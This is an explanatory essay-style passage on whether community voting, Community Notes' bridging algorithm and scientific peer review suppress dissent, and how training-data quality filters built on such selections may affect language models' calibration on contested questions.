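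A comment's early lead in votes can grow without anyone conforming, because Reddit shows highly rated comments to more people. Voters might also follow the existing score because they take it as a sign of quality. Giving randomly chosen comments an extra vote at the start would show whether early votes cause later ones, and hiding scores from some readers would help separate the effect of conformity from that of visibility. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people who saw early feedback tended to follow it, so their errors were no longer independent. Forty upvotes may therefore represent far fewer than forty separate judgements.

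High scores for well-known users are similarly hard to interpret. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) notes that an answerer's ability can raise both their reputation and the votes on their current answer. A correlation between reputation and votes therefore does not prove that voters defer to reputation.

### Publishing only what opponents agree on

Community Notes, on the social network X, tries to prevent a majority from deciding everything. Volunteers write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate them. Until February 2022, the system published a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. It now uses a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give its basic model of the rating that user u gives to note n:

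predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for the whole system, iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems regardless of viewpoint. The algorithm learns the user's viewpoint, fᵤ, and the note's viewpoint, fₙ, entirely from the ratings. If one camp likes a note and the other rejects it, the product fᵤ × fₙ accounts for the split, and iₙ stays low. If both camps like it, iₙ rises, and the system can publish the note once iₙ reaches about 0.4.

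This lets a minority block a note, but it doesn't help the minority publish a view the majority rejects. When a question divides the camps, probably no note will be published. Andreou and Sirivianos examined 2.3 million notes with at least five ratings, using data up to June 2026, and found that X had published 10.85% of them. The rate varied greatly by subject.

| Subject of the note | Share published |
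|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| AI and technology | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
| Climate | 8.7% |
| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

They also found that a single left-right scale misses some disagreements. Adding a second dimension, which they interpret as trust in institutions, reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A note quoting a health agency could go unpublished because sceptics reject it, as could a sceptic's note that everyone else rejects. Some of these divisive notes may also have been less helpful. Adding the second dimension to the model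 would not by itself get them published, because their iₙ was low with or without it.

The notes that X does publish seem fairly reliable. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, cite early studies that found them about as accurate as professional fact-checks. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, reports only that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains. Bertani and colleagues also asked ten people to judge 160 notes from before and after the algorithm changed. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 compared with 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant.

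None of this includes the accurate notes that were never published. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study finding that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never got a published one. It also cites evidence that accurate notes are less likely to succeed on more polarising content. In simulations, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found that the algorithm left many helpful notes unpublished, and that it could fail if 5% to 20% of raters tried to suppress them. Those results depend on assumptions about how biased raters are. Published notes appear on average 26 hours after the post, but a post typically gets half its reposts within about six hours. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes published had been broadly declining since May 2024.

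### When raters are rewarded for agreeing

In September 2022, Community Notes began scoring volunteers on whether their ratings matched each note's final status. New volunteers need a high enough score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues reconstructed the system's estimates of raters' viewpoints before and after this change. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained in it moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and their agreement with a note's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial posts also received fewer notes relative to other posts.

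Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as conformity, with people in the minority learning to predict the outcome and vote for it. But Bertani and colleagues found a similar decline in polarisation beginning in March 2022, after the bridging algorithm arrived but before the new scores did, and they interpret it as people becoming less partisan. Some of the later decline may therefore have continued an existing trend. Neither study could randomly assign the rules.

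The two explanations have opposite implications for dissent. The system becomes more accurate if raters stop rejecting good notes from the other side, but less accurate if they hide honest objections. Both changes would look the same in the ratings, so researchers would need to compare the ratings with independent checks of each note's accuracy, particularly for notes the majority misjudged.

### How forum votes reach language models

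OpenAI first collected pages linked from Reddit to train GPT-2, and later included such pages in the reference set for GPT-3's filter. A vote on a Reddit link could therefore affect which pages GPT-2 trained on and, indirectly, which other pages GPT-3's filter kept.

A link needed only three net upvotes, which it could get in any one of Reddit's communities. A page that a large science forum would vote down could qualify with a few supporters in a smaller forum. This probably preserved more dissent than the votes of any single community would have. It also let in falsehoods that had some supporters, and readers upvote links for being funny or interesting as well as for being right.

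Half of the reference set for DCLM's filter consists of popular answers from one forum, "Explain Like I'm Five". But its developers trained the filter to distinguish those answers from random web pages, not from the forum's unpopular answers. A rejected answer in the same style would probably score nearly as well as a popular one. The filter therefore selects web pages more for the forum's writing style than for its voters' opinions. Opinions could still matter if voters consistently reject a view with a distinctive vocabulary, since those words would then be rarer in the reference set than on the web.

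The evidence on deletion applies only partly to filters. A filter works on text that people have already written, so it doesn't pressure anyone to conform or leave. Forum moderation also affects what people post. A crawler cannot collect an objection that someone decided not to post, so loosening the filter will not add it to the training data.

Bias in individual forums matters less when a developer collects text from many of them. If left-leaning moderators delete conservative comments on one forum and right-leaning moderators delete liberal ones on another, a crawl of both can still contain both positions, though with fewer direct exchanges between them. A developer loses this protection by using one forum as the reference set for a quality filter, because that forum's bias then influences which pages the filter keeps from every other site.

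## Does peer review hold back new and dissenting ideas?

In peer review, a few researchers who know the subject read a paper or grant proposal before an editor or committee decides whether to publish or fund it. Scientists have long complained that this favours safe work. The evidence partly supports them, but it differs between grants and journals and between two meanings of "safe".

### Novelty and dissent

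A paper is novel if it combines existing knowledge in an unusual way, and dissenting if it contradicts what its reviewers believe. A chemist who borrows a method from astronomy to date paintings is doing novel work that may not upset anyone. A team that runs an ordinary drug trial and finds that a popular drug doesn't work is dissenting without being novel.

Most studies measure novelty rather than dissent, because a computer can count unusual combinations of keywords or references in thousands of papers, while measuring dissent requires knowing what the reviewers believed beforehand. The range of views in the scientific literature depends mainly on how reviewers treat dissent, so most of the evidence about that range is indirect.

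### Grant proposals

The strongest evidence against grant review comes from an experiment at an American medical school, reported in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016). In it, 142 medical researchers judged 150 short proposals on a hormonal disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them.

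*The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the team measured novelty. A librarian gave each proposal about 12 standard medical keywords, and the team calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in any of the 22 million articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. A proposal one standard deviation more novel than another ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, or about seven places out of 150.

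The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the less novel ones, scores rose with novelty. Evaluators' doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. But the team could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that very novel ideas may be less promising on average.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators to proposals at random and found that specialists were harsher. Evaluators whose own research was closest to a proposal scored it about 1.1 points lower than those whose research was furthest from it. The researchers think specialists notice more faults. Self-interest seems a less likely explanation, because specialists were no harder on novel proposals than on others.

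Novelty does not always count against a proposal. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined renewal decisions for 103,164 funding periods of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency renewed novel projects more often than others, but it renewed risky projects less often by all four measures of risk in the study.

| What made a project risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth, compared with the safest tenth |
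|---|---|
| Its results were outstanding or failed completely | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| It disrupted earlier work instead of building on it | 11.1 points lower |
| It departed from the scientist's own earlier research | 6.9 points lower |
| It differed from what others in the field were studying | 4.0 points lower |

Disruption is the closest of these to dissent, and it had the largest penalty. Some of the penalty may be deserved, since risky projects fail more often. But when the agency renewed risky projects, patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer projects, which suggests that reviewers may be too cautious. The analysis includes only projects that had already won a grant, so it probably understates the penalty.

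Oxley (2025), in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, observed 75 grant panels and interviewed 82 of their members to study how caution arises. Panellists paid more attention to a proposal's faults than to its potential, and discussion tended to strengthen this habit. The habit was stronger when the instructions defined a top-scoring proposal as one with no faults. It was also stronger when there was money for only a few proposals, because panellists then saw their job as finding reasons to reject. In an experiment in *Peer review* (2022), a proposal's risks also predicted reviewers' scores better than its strengths did.

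Another explanation, from *Choose Your Moments*, is that funders usually average the scores, and novel ideas are less likely to get high scores from everyone. That would require novel proposals to divide reviewers more than others do, but in Boudreau and colleagues' experiment the spread of scores was about the same at every level of novelty.

### Finished papers

Journals seem to treat novelty better. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is novel research worth doing?*, obtained the records of 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. They measured novelty by looking at which journals appeared together in a manuscript's reference list. For each pair of journals, they calculated

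z = (observed − expected) / standard deviation

where "observed" is how often all papers that year cited the two journals together, and "expected" is how often they would have done so if citations had been shuffled at random. A low z means an unusual pair. A manuscript counted as novel if its most unusual pairs had very low values, and as conventional if its typical pair had a high value. It could be both, for example if it applied one idea from geology to a standard problem in cell biology.

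The journals accepted 32% of these manuscripts on average. The acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth, and 19.9 points higher for the most conventional fifth than for the least conventional. A new idea therefore had the best chance of being published when the rest of the paper drew on familiar work. The exception was *Cell*, whose editors were less likely to send highly conventional papers to reviewers.

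Two other studies seem to show the opposite. In one, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan examined 773,311 papers from 2001 and classed 11% of them as novel, according to the World Economic Forum's summary, *Why we might be overlooking important scientific breakthroughs*. The novel papers were less likely to appear in the most cited journals and often received few citations for years, but they eventually had a much higher chance of being among the top 1% most cited. Most of that influence was in other fields, so reviewers within a paper's own field may struggle to predict it.

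In *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process?*, Liang, Mao and Li looked at how long journals took to accept more than 700,000 medical papers. The predicted time rose from 100 days to 137 as their novelty score rose from −0.1 to 0.1. The score measures how far a paper disrupted earlier knowledge, so it may also capture some dissent. But they had data only on accepted papers, and a five-week delay makes little difference to a language model trained on the paper years later.

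### Why grants and journals might differ

One explanation is that a finished paper contains results. Teplitskiy and colleagues describe a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which reviewers value ideas that change their minds, which have to be ideas they initially doubt. A paper's author has evidence to overcome that doubt, but a proposal's author has little. Unbiased reviewers could therefore reject an idea as a proposal and welcome it as a paper.

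Most of the preference for novelty came from editors rather than reviewers. In the combined data, reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to a manuscript's novelty. Editors, however, sent the most novel fifth of manuscripts to reviewers 5.6 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. After reading the reviews, they accepted novel manuscripts 7 points more often than others that reviewers had liked equally. At *Cell*, the gap at this stage was 18 points. Grant panels usually have nobody in a comparable role looking for work that will attract attention.

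Authors also choose where to submit their work. If those with the most unusual ideas expect rejection and submit to less prestigious journals instead, novel papers will be rarer in top journals even if their editors like novelty. This would reconcile Teplitskiy and colleagues' result with that of Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, who had no data on submissions.

Missing data may account for some of the difference too. Teplitskiy and colleagues took most reference lists from published versions, so a rejected manuscript entered the analysis only if they could find it in print elsewhere. They could not find 46% of the manuscripts that *Cell* rejected. A journal might accept 30 of 100 novel manuscripts and 30 of 100 ordinary ones. If 28 of the rejected novel manuscripts and 42 of the rejected ordinary ones later appeared elsewhere, the journal would seem to accept 52% of novel manuscripts and 42%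 of ordinary ones, although it treated them identically. The researchers think a large bias is unlikely, because novelty also predicted acceptance at *Cell* when they measured it in the submitted manuscripts.

### When reviewers disagree with the result

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether evidence is enough to win over sceptical reviewers, or whether a well-run study does worse when its result is unwelcome. The participants were 75 people who had reviewed for a behaviourist psychology journal. Critics of behaviourism argued that rewarding children for a task makes them lose interest in it once the rewards stop, and almost all behaviourists denied this. Mahoney sent the reviewers a made-up study of the question. Every version had the same introduction and methods, but the results differed, and in some versions Mahoney swapped the labels on two lines of a graph.

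Sixty-seven reviewers replied. The ratings below run from 0 to 6. For the recommendation, 0 means reject, 2 accept after major revisions, 4 accept after minor revisions, and 6 accept as is.

| Version | Rating of the methods | Recommendation | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results contradicted it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results included | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
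| Mixed results, discussion in favour | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, discussion against | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The paper accidentally included an impossible step, dividing eight children into groups of three. Of the reviewers who read the welcome results, 3 of 12 noticed the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who read the unwelcome ones.

Giving lower ratings to studies with unwelcome results can be reasonable. Suppose a reviewer is 80% sure that rewards do no harm, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the study is sound. A sound study gives the right answer 90% of the time and an unsound one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a welcome result should raise the reviewer's confidence in the study to 78%, and an unwelcome one should lower it to 55%. This is justified only if the reviewer has good evidence for the 80%. When a whole field shares a mistaken belief, the same reasoning leads each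 reviewer to distrust the studies that would correct it.

Uneven checking is harder to defend. If reviewers look for errors mainly in papers they disagree with, more errors will remain in papers that support the majority view. A reader could then conclude that dissenters do poorer work.

Mahoney's experiment was small, concerned one dispute nearly fifty years ago, and inferred people's beliefs from the journal they reviewed for. Manuscripts with mixed results also got the worst reviews, so reviewers apparently disliked ambiguity at least as much as disagreement. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes a larger experiment, in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedics journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. One version reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers of the no-difference version found more errors, gave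 the methods lower scores and were less likely to recommend publication. A finding of no difference is dissent when most doctors believe the treatment works, but it isn't always. The magazine Discover, reporting on a later field experiment with a similar design, notes that earlier experiments generally found larger effects.

### Schools of thought

Scientists who share methods and assumptions often write papers together, so co-author networks roughly show a field's rival camps. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) used such a network to study reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts at *PLOS ONE*, which tells reviewers to judge only whether a study is scientifically valid, not whether it is important. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), scores were about 0.11 points higher for each step closer the reviewer was to the authors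 in the network.

Favours between friends don't fully explain this. Reviewers who had worked with an author's co-authors gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, although neither group had much to gain. The researchers think closer reviewers more often belonged to the author's school of thought and shared its views on disputed questions. They did not measure the manuscripts' quality, so they can't tell whether close reviewers were too generous or distant ones too harsh.

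This does not necessarily conflict with the medical school experiment, where evaluators were harsher on proposals closer to their own work. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by subject, and two people who study the same disease can belong to opposing camps. The evaluators also did not know whose proposals they were reading.

Preferences for certain methods can also put pressure on authors before a paper is rejected. *Addressing animal methods bias through government-led initiatives* cites a survey in which 46% of researchers said reviewers had asked them to add animal experiments to a study that had none, and 31% said they had added animal experiments because they expected such a request. The two groups may overlap. A comparison of accepted and rejected papers would miss the changes made in advance, because journals have no record of them.

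There is less evidence on political bias. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites studies in which reviewers judged research more favourably when it supported their political views, and argues that people who keep quiet as a result create a false impression of consensus. The effect is probably strongest in fields such as social psychology, where findings often have political implications and most researchers are liberal.

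### How much error does review catch?

Reviewers seem to miss most mistakes, which weakens the argument that catching them might justify some loss of dissent. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a medical journal added nine major errors to each of three papers and sent them to 607 reviewers. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 of the nine. If each reviewer independently has a 29% chance of noticing a given error, two would catch half of the errors and three would catch 64%. Real reviewers probably overlook many of the same errors, so these figures are optimistic. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the gaps in reports of clinical trials.

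Reviewers at *Nature Communications* directed their criticism disproportionately at papers' central claims and less at their presentation. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science* by using a language model to sort the journal's correspondence between reviewers and authors from 2017 to 2024. They looked only at papers the journal went on to publish.

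In *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, Boudreau (2026) reviews 52 experiments and concludes that peer review is better at rejecting unacceptable work than at ranking good work. Longpre and colleagues' quality filter likewise helped most at its mildest setting. Journals that accept a small fraction of submissions have to make the fine distinctions that reviewers make least reliably.

### Rejected papers that became highly cited

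Siler, Lee and Bero traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the three journals accepted 62 and rejected 946, and that other journals later published 757 of the rejected manuscripts. The accepted papers received more citations on average, but the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. Editors had turned down 12 of those 14 without sending them to reviewers.

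Rejected papers made up 757 of the 819 that were eventually published, so if acceptance had no connection with later citations, all 14 would still come from the rejected group about a third of the time. The journals were good at predicting which papers would be cited more on average, but apparently no better than chance at spotting the few that would be cited most. Because citations measure attention, the result also does not show that the journals rejected true claims or dissenting ones.

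Few rejected papers turn out to be important work that reviewers missed. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compared manuscripts that one journal had rejected with other papers in the journal that later published them. For 93% of the journals studied, the rejected manuscripts received fewer citations than the median paper, and on average they received only 40% as many.

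Editors make most of these decisions alone. The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals* describes an analysis of more than 110,000 submissions to two journals. Editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances* before peer review. Authors at the most prestigious institutions had 11.6% of their papers accepted, compared with 3.4% at the least prestigious. The researchers could not assess the papers' quality, so they don't know how much of this gap reflects reputation. Experiments on reviewers' beliefs, such as Mahoney's, apply only to the minority of papers that editors send to review.

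### Published papers as examples of good text

Reviewers can reject a paper for its conclusion, but a classifier that compares wording with a reference set does not follow the argument. We can therefore infer little about the classifier's own decisions from evidence on reviewers' beliefs. That evidence matters more when a developer uses published papers as the reference set, because reviewers helped select those papers.

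A classifier that uses published papers as its reference set favours wording that is more common in those papers than on the web. It will therefore put a dissenting view at a disadvantage if that view appears less often in journals than on the web. In a technical dispute that the public ignores, journals may contain more dissent than the web, and the classifier would then favour the dissenting view. As with forums, a developer can reduce the bias of individual journals by drawing papers from many of them, including less prestigious ones. This wider sample can include papers that other journals rejected, since four fifths of the manuscripts rejected by the three journals that Siler and colleagues studied were published elsewhere.

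Journals can also influence filtered text without being in the reference set. FineWeb-Edu's classifier multiplied the share of academic writing by about 3.6 and that of personal blogs by about 0.7. Suppose that 10% of the pages on a question are academic and the rest are blogs, and that 2% of the academic pages and 20% of the blogs dissent. If the classifier keeps dissenting and other pages of each kind at the same rate, dissent falls from 18% of the pages to 13.5%. The filter reduces dissent here without evaluating any argument, by giving more weight to a literature whose arguments reviewers have judged.

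Grant rejections, like hostile forums, can stop a text from being written. Boudreau and colleagues cite research that found scientists abandon a third to a half of the projects funders reject.

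## Does filtering make a model overconfident on contested questions?

If journals turn away some dissenting papers, the published literature looks more united than the researchers in the field are. Similarly, if a quality filter removes a larger share of the minority's pages than of the majority's, a model may treat the majority view as more certain. Whether this makes the model's confidence more or less accurate depends on how often the majority is right.

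### Being right and reporting opinion

Suppose a user asks a model how likely it is that dark matter exists and what share of astronomers think it does, and the model answers 90% to both. The answer about astronomers is correct if a survey finds that 90% of them think so. The answer about dark matter is well calibrated if nine in ten of all the claims the model rates 90% likely are true.

A model can be accurate about how many experts hold a view but not about how likely the view is to be true, or the reverse, because majorities of the same size have different track records. Views that 90% of experts hold might be right 99% of the time in a mature field and 70% in a new one. The public may be divided differently from experts, and on a technical question its opinion is poor evidence of what is true.

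### Why a base model's confidence might follow its training text

Suppose 80% of the documents on a question state view A and 20% state view B. If a model gives A the probability p, its average prediction error in pretraining is

L(p) = −[0.8 ln p + 0.2 ln(1 − p)]

The average loss is lowest at p = 0.8, where it is 0.50, and rises to 0.61 at p = 0.94, so training pushes the model towards 80%. If a filter changes the split to 94 to 6, training pushes the model towards 94% instead.

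Kalai and colleagues make a more general version of this argument. They consider raising or lowering the probability of every text that a model rates above some threshold, all by the same factor. If this improved the model's predictions, ordinary training should already have done it. A well-trained base model should therefore be roughly calibrated without any special effort.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, extend the idea from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same thing, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where that share is 70%, moving some probability away from the most common answer would improve its predictions. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly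 when no such adjustment would help. They also argue, with a partial proof, that pretraining makes these adjustments when the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

The experiments, more than 650 in all, tested models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

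In both arguments, calibration means matching the training text. Most text about trivia is right, so matching it is nearly the same as being right, but this may not hold for contested questions. If 94% of the filtered pages support a view that has an 80% chance of being true, a model that matches those pages perfectly will be overconfident. The theory therefore predicts that an uneven filter will shift a base model's confidence, but neither team tested this by changing the training text.

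### Documents do not all count equally

A model's confidence will not exactly match the share of documents supporting each claim. In one experiment from *Formality is Favored*, researchers trained Llama 2 on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people, with five texts for each version. The model gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version 64% of the time, and than to the social media version 61% of the time.

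The researchers think that models learn which kinds of text usually agree with other texts. To test this, they attributed some biographies to two groups of made-up newspapers. When other texts supported one group nine times as often as the other, the model came to favour that group's claims about other people too. When the support was equal, it had almost no preference. A view found mostly in informal posts may therefore influence the model less than its share of the pages suggests. If so, removing those posts would change the model's confidence less than expected from that share.

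A model may also give a view less weight if the view's supporters disagree among themselves. In Krestnikov's experiments, models gave scattered arithmetic mistakes somewhat less probability than their share of the training text. Dissenters who each propose a different alternative might be at a similar disadvantage, although opinions are much less clear-cut than arithmetic.

Extra documents also have diminishing returns. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained an existing eight-billion-parameter model on documents that asserted 40 false facts. The model's rate of belief was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. A model may also have no single level of confidence to measure, because factual predictions depend heavily on how the question is worded, according to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research.

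### The same filter can help or harm

Suppose, despite these limits, that a model's confidence in a view equals the share of documents that support it. If 80 of every 100 pages support the majority view and 20 support the minority view, a filter that keeps 10% of the majority's pages and 2.5% of the minority's leaves 8 and 0.5. The majority's share, and therefore the model's confidence in the majority view, rises from 80% to 94%.

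The Brier score measures the cost of this change. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower is better. If the model gives the majority view probability p and such views are right a fraction q of the time, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) is uncertainty that no choice of p can remove, and (p − q)² is the penalty for stating the wrong level of confidence.

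| How often the majority is right | Score at 80% confidence, before filtering | Score at 94% confidence, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (contested questions) | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| 99% (settled questions) | 0.046 | 0.012 |

The filter makes the model overconfident on the contested questions and corrects its underconfidence on the settled ones. It improves the score on a given type of question only if majorities are right more than about 87% of the time, which is halfway between the two levels of confidence.

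Averaging over contested questions and questions with known answers can hide the harm. On a test with equal numbers of each, the score would improve from 0.103 to 0.096 (lower is better), even though the model had become worse on the contested questions. Standard tests consist almost entirely of questions with known answers, so a developer who used them to tune a filter would see mostly the benefit.

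Overconfidence also affects whether a model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues propose instructing models to answer test questions only if they are more than, say, 90% confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. On the contested questions, the unfiltered model would decline to answer and score zero, while the filtered model would answer and lose an average of one point per question. On the settled questions, the filtered model would gain an average of 0.9 points per question, while the unfiltered model would still score zero.

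The example depends on the unfiltered web having the right balance on contested questions, and it may not. If campaigners have filled the web with a weak minority view, removing some of their pages could bring the model's confidence closer to the right level. A filter that kept more of the minority's pages would make the model less confident.

### How well do models match graded expert confidence?

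The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many of its statements with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, based on the evidence and on how far experts agree. This makes them unusually good material for testing models on uncertain questions. *ClimateX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) collected 8,094 of these statements, removed the labels from a test set of 300, and asked models to supply them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) repeated the test with newer models. The last column below gives the average amount by which each model's rating was too high, on a scale from 0 (low) to 3 (very high).

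| Who or what chose the label | Correct labels | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Three people without climate expertise | 36.2% | not given |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 0.28 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 36.2% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% | 0.07 |
| Small classifier trained on the other statements | 53.7% | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% | 0.03 |

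Guessing would give 25%. Nearly all the models rated statements too highly on average, especially those that experts had labelled "low" or "medium". Some of this apparent overconfidence on open questions would appear in any model that could barely tell the labels apart, because it would give everything middling ratings, which are too high for weak claims and too low for strong ones. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 overrated "low" and "medium" statements even in a set-up where its ratings were slightly too low overall.

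More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence rose from 6% with no written reasoning to 21% with 384 tokens of it. Lacombe and colleagues found the same pattern with 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has graded by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. They attribute the large gain from web search to better access to evidence. But the IPCC prints its confidence label after each statement, so a search might have found the label itself.

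These results come from finished models, which differ in far more than their filters, but one result bears indirectly on filtering. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 told the labels apart about twice as well for the IPCC report published before its training data ended as for the two published afterwards. This is weak evidence because the reports cover different topics, but it suggests that models report expert confidence better when they have trained on the relevant text. Filters such as FineWeb-Edu's, which greatly increase the share of academic writing, could therefore improve a model's account of what experts think while also removing dissent found outside academic writing.

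### Overconfidence that filtering does not explain

Finished assistants are often overconfident on questions that don't involve disputed opinions. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic problems and underconfident on easy science questions.

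One of the six sets asked models to guess how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the true probability, so the researchers knew how confident a model should be. The models averaged 34% confidence that their guess was within one year, when the true probability was about 10%. Over all the life-expectancy questions, reasoning models were close to the right level, with 53.5% confidence and 54.2% accuracy, while other chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. This study compared different models on a task with a well-defined calculation, whereas the climate study varied how long one model reasoned, which may explain why their results seem to conflict.

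Contested questions are usually hard, so a model is likely to be somewhat overconfident on them even if its training data wasn't filtered. Michael and colleagues note that if a model's confidence is only loosely tied to its accuracy, its accuracy will fall faster than its confidence as questions get harder.

Post-training is another cause. In OpenAI's measurements, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on preference judgements was much worse. All three had the same pretraining data, so filtering that data cannot explain the difference. Miscalibrated models can also be underconfident.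 When base models reasoned in writing about school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right but made up too small a share of the 50 sampled answers.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it comes from a user.

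Developers also have an incentive to train models to guess. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave at most partial credit. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. In the 2023 climate test, models said they didn't know in at most 4% of cases, though their instructions had told them they were knowledgeable assistants.

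The effect of filtering itself on overconfidence is unknown, because nobody appears to have taken two base models that differ only in the filter and compared their calibration separately on contested and settled questions.

### When the evidence itself is one-sided

Comparisons with public opinion are cruder than the climate tests. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots answered a questionnaire from the 2022 Danish election that matches voters with candidates. Their answers placed them in the centre or to the left of it, and they favoured certain parties when asked whom to vote for. This is evidence of a default position, but a model can have one and still know how voters are divided. A better test would be to ask the model to estimate survey results.

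A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it is to judge whether an answer is one-sided for a bad reason. In *The Washington Post*'s *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked chatbots more than two dozen political questions, asked for answers of no more than 30 words, and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, while Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

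A critic reran the test on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Claude with the original instructions and got similar results. The critic then relaxed the conditions one at a time.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No special instructions at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

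The last row includes only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one, which excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. Much of the original result therefore came from the short answers and the choice of questions. But a model can present both sides and still lean towards one. The critic found that 73% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions showed at least some preference for the left, as did 30% of Claude's.

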